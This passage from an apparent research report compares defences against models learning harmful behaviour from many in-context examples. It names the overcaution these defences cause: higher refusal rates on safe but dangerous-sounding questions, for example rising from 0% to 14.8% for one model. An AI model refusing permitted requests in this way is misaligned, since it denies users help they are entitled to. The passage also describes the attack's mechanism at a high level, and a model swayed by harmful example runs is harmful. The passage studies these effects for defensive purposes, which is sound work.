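A defence can also make a model refuse safe requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Ordinary questions are a poor test of this. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences that caused refusals on fewer than 1% of science, maths and programming questions. The same defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points on safe questions worded like dangerous ones. "Is it safe to take these two medicines together?" could easily be such a question.

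The table compares the measured side effects of the main remedies. Where it gives two figures, the first is without the remedy and the second is with it.

| Remedy | Refusal of safe requests | Other abilities | Learning a new task from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 safety demonstrations (Sun and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B: 0% → 14.8%; Qwen3-30B: 0% → 0.8% | Tool use fell by 4.3 and 2.4 points on average in two tests | Not measured |
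| One safe example at the end (Chen and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B: 9.0% → 9.2%; Qwen2.5-7B: 19.3% → 19.7% | Llama-3.1-8B's average score: 33.9 → 33.6 | Not measured in the main tests |
| Fine-tuning on long harmful runs (Ackerman and Panickssery) | Significantly lower | Conversation score: 7.85 → 7.73 out of 10, not a significant change | Essentially unchanged |

The last result is the most direct evidence that developers can reduce the susceptibility while still letting the model learn useful things from examples. The model received no instructions, only up to 64 examples that turned a string of ones and zeros into a string of the words "odd" and "even". It learned the rule about as well after fine-tuning as before. However, the training had included exercises with number sequences, and the test did not measure whether the model still learned tone, length or layout from examples.

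The fine-tuned model's style did change somewhat. It used fewer lists and explained less, and nobody checked whether the lost explanations included necessary warnings. Two judging models compared its answers in long ordinary conversations with the original model's. They rated the two models' answers equally appropriate when they saw each answer separately. When they saw both together, they preferred the original model's answer 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20%.

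Other training has had much worse side effects. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a dataset of refusals and ordinary tool use, its safety rate at the start of a session rose from 44% to 91%, but its accuracy on a demanding tool-use test fell from 64% to 17%. The choice of training data therefore seems to matter at least as much as the decision to fine-tune.

Developers may be unable to remove the susceptibility entirely. Schaeffer notes that learning from harmful and harmless examples often follows the same scaling law, a formula for how the effect grows with the number of examples. This is what we would expect if both relied on the same ability. But similar curves don't prove that the mechanisms are identical, and even if they are, training might still change when the model uses that mechanism. Narrower interventions also suggest that harmful and useful influence can be partly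 separated. Switching off certain attention heads, marking harmful text as evidence and removing old assistant turns have each reduced unwanted influence while preserving at least some useful behaviour.

How well training can reduce the influence of examples probably depends on which feature the model should ignore. For refusals, developers can state the goal fairly clearly. The model should not start helping with dangerous requests, however many examples show an assistant doing so, and training can reward that directly. Brevity is harder because the quiz developer wants the model to copy it for the next trivia question, and also for the question about medicines as long as the warning fits in a short answer. Training would therefore have to teach the model what a short answer must still contain.
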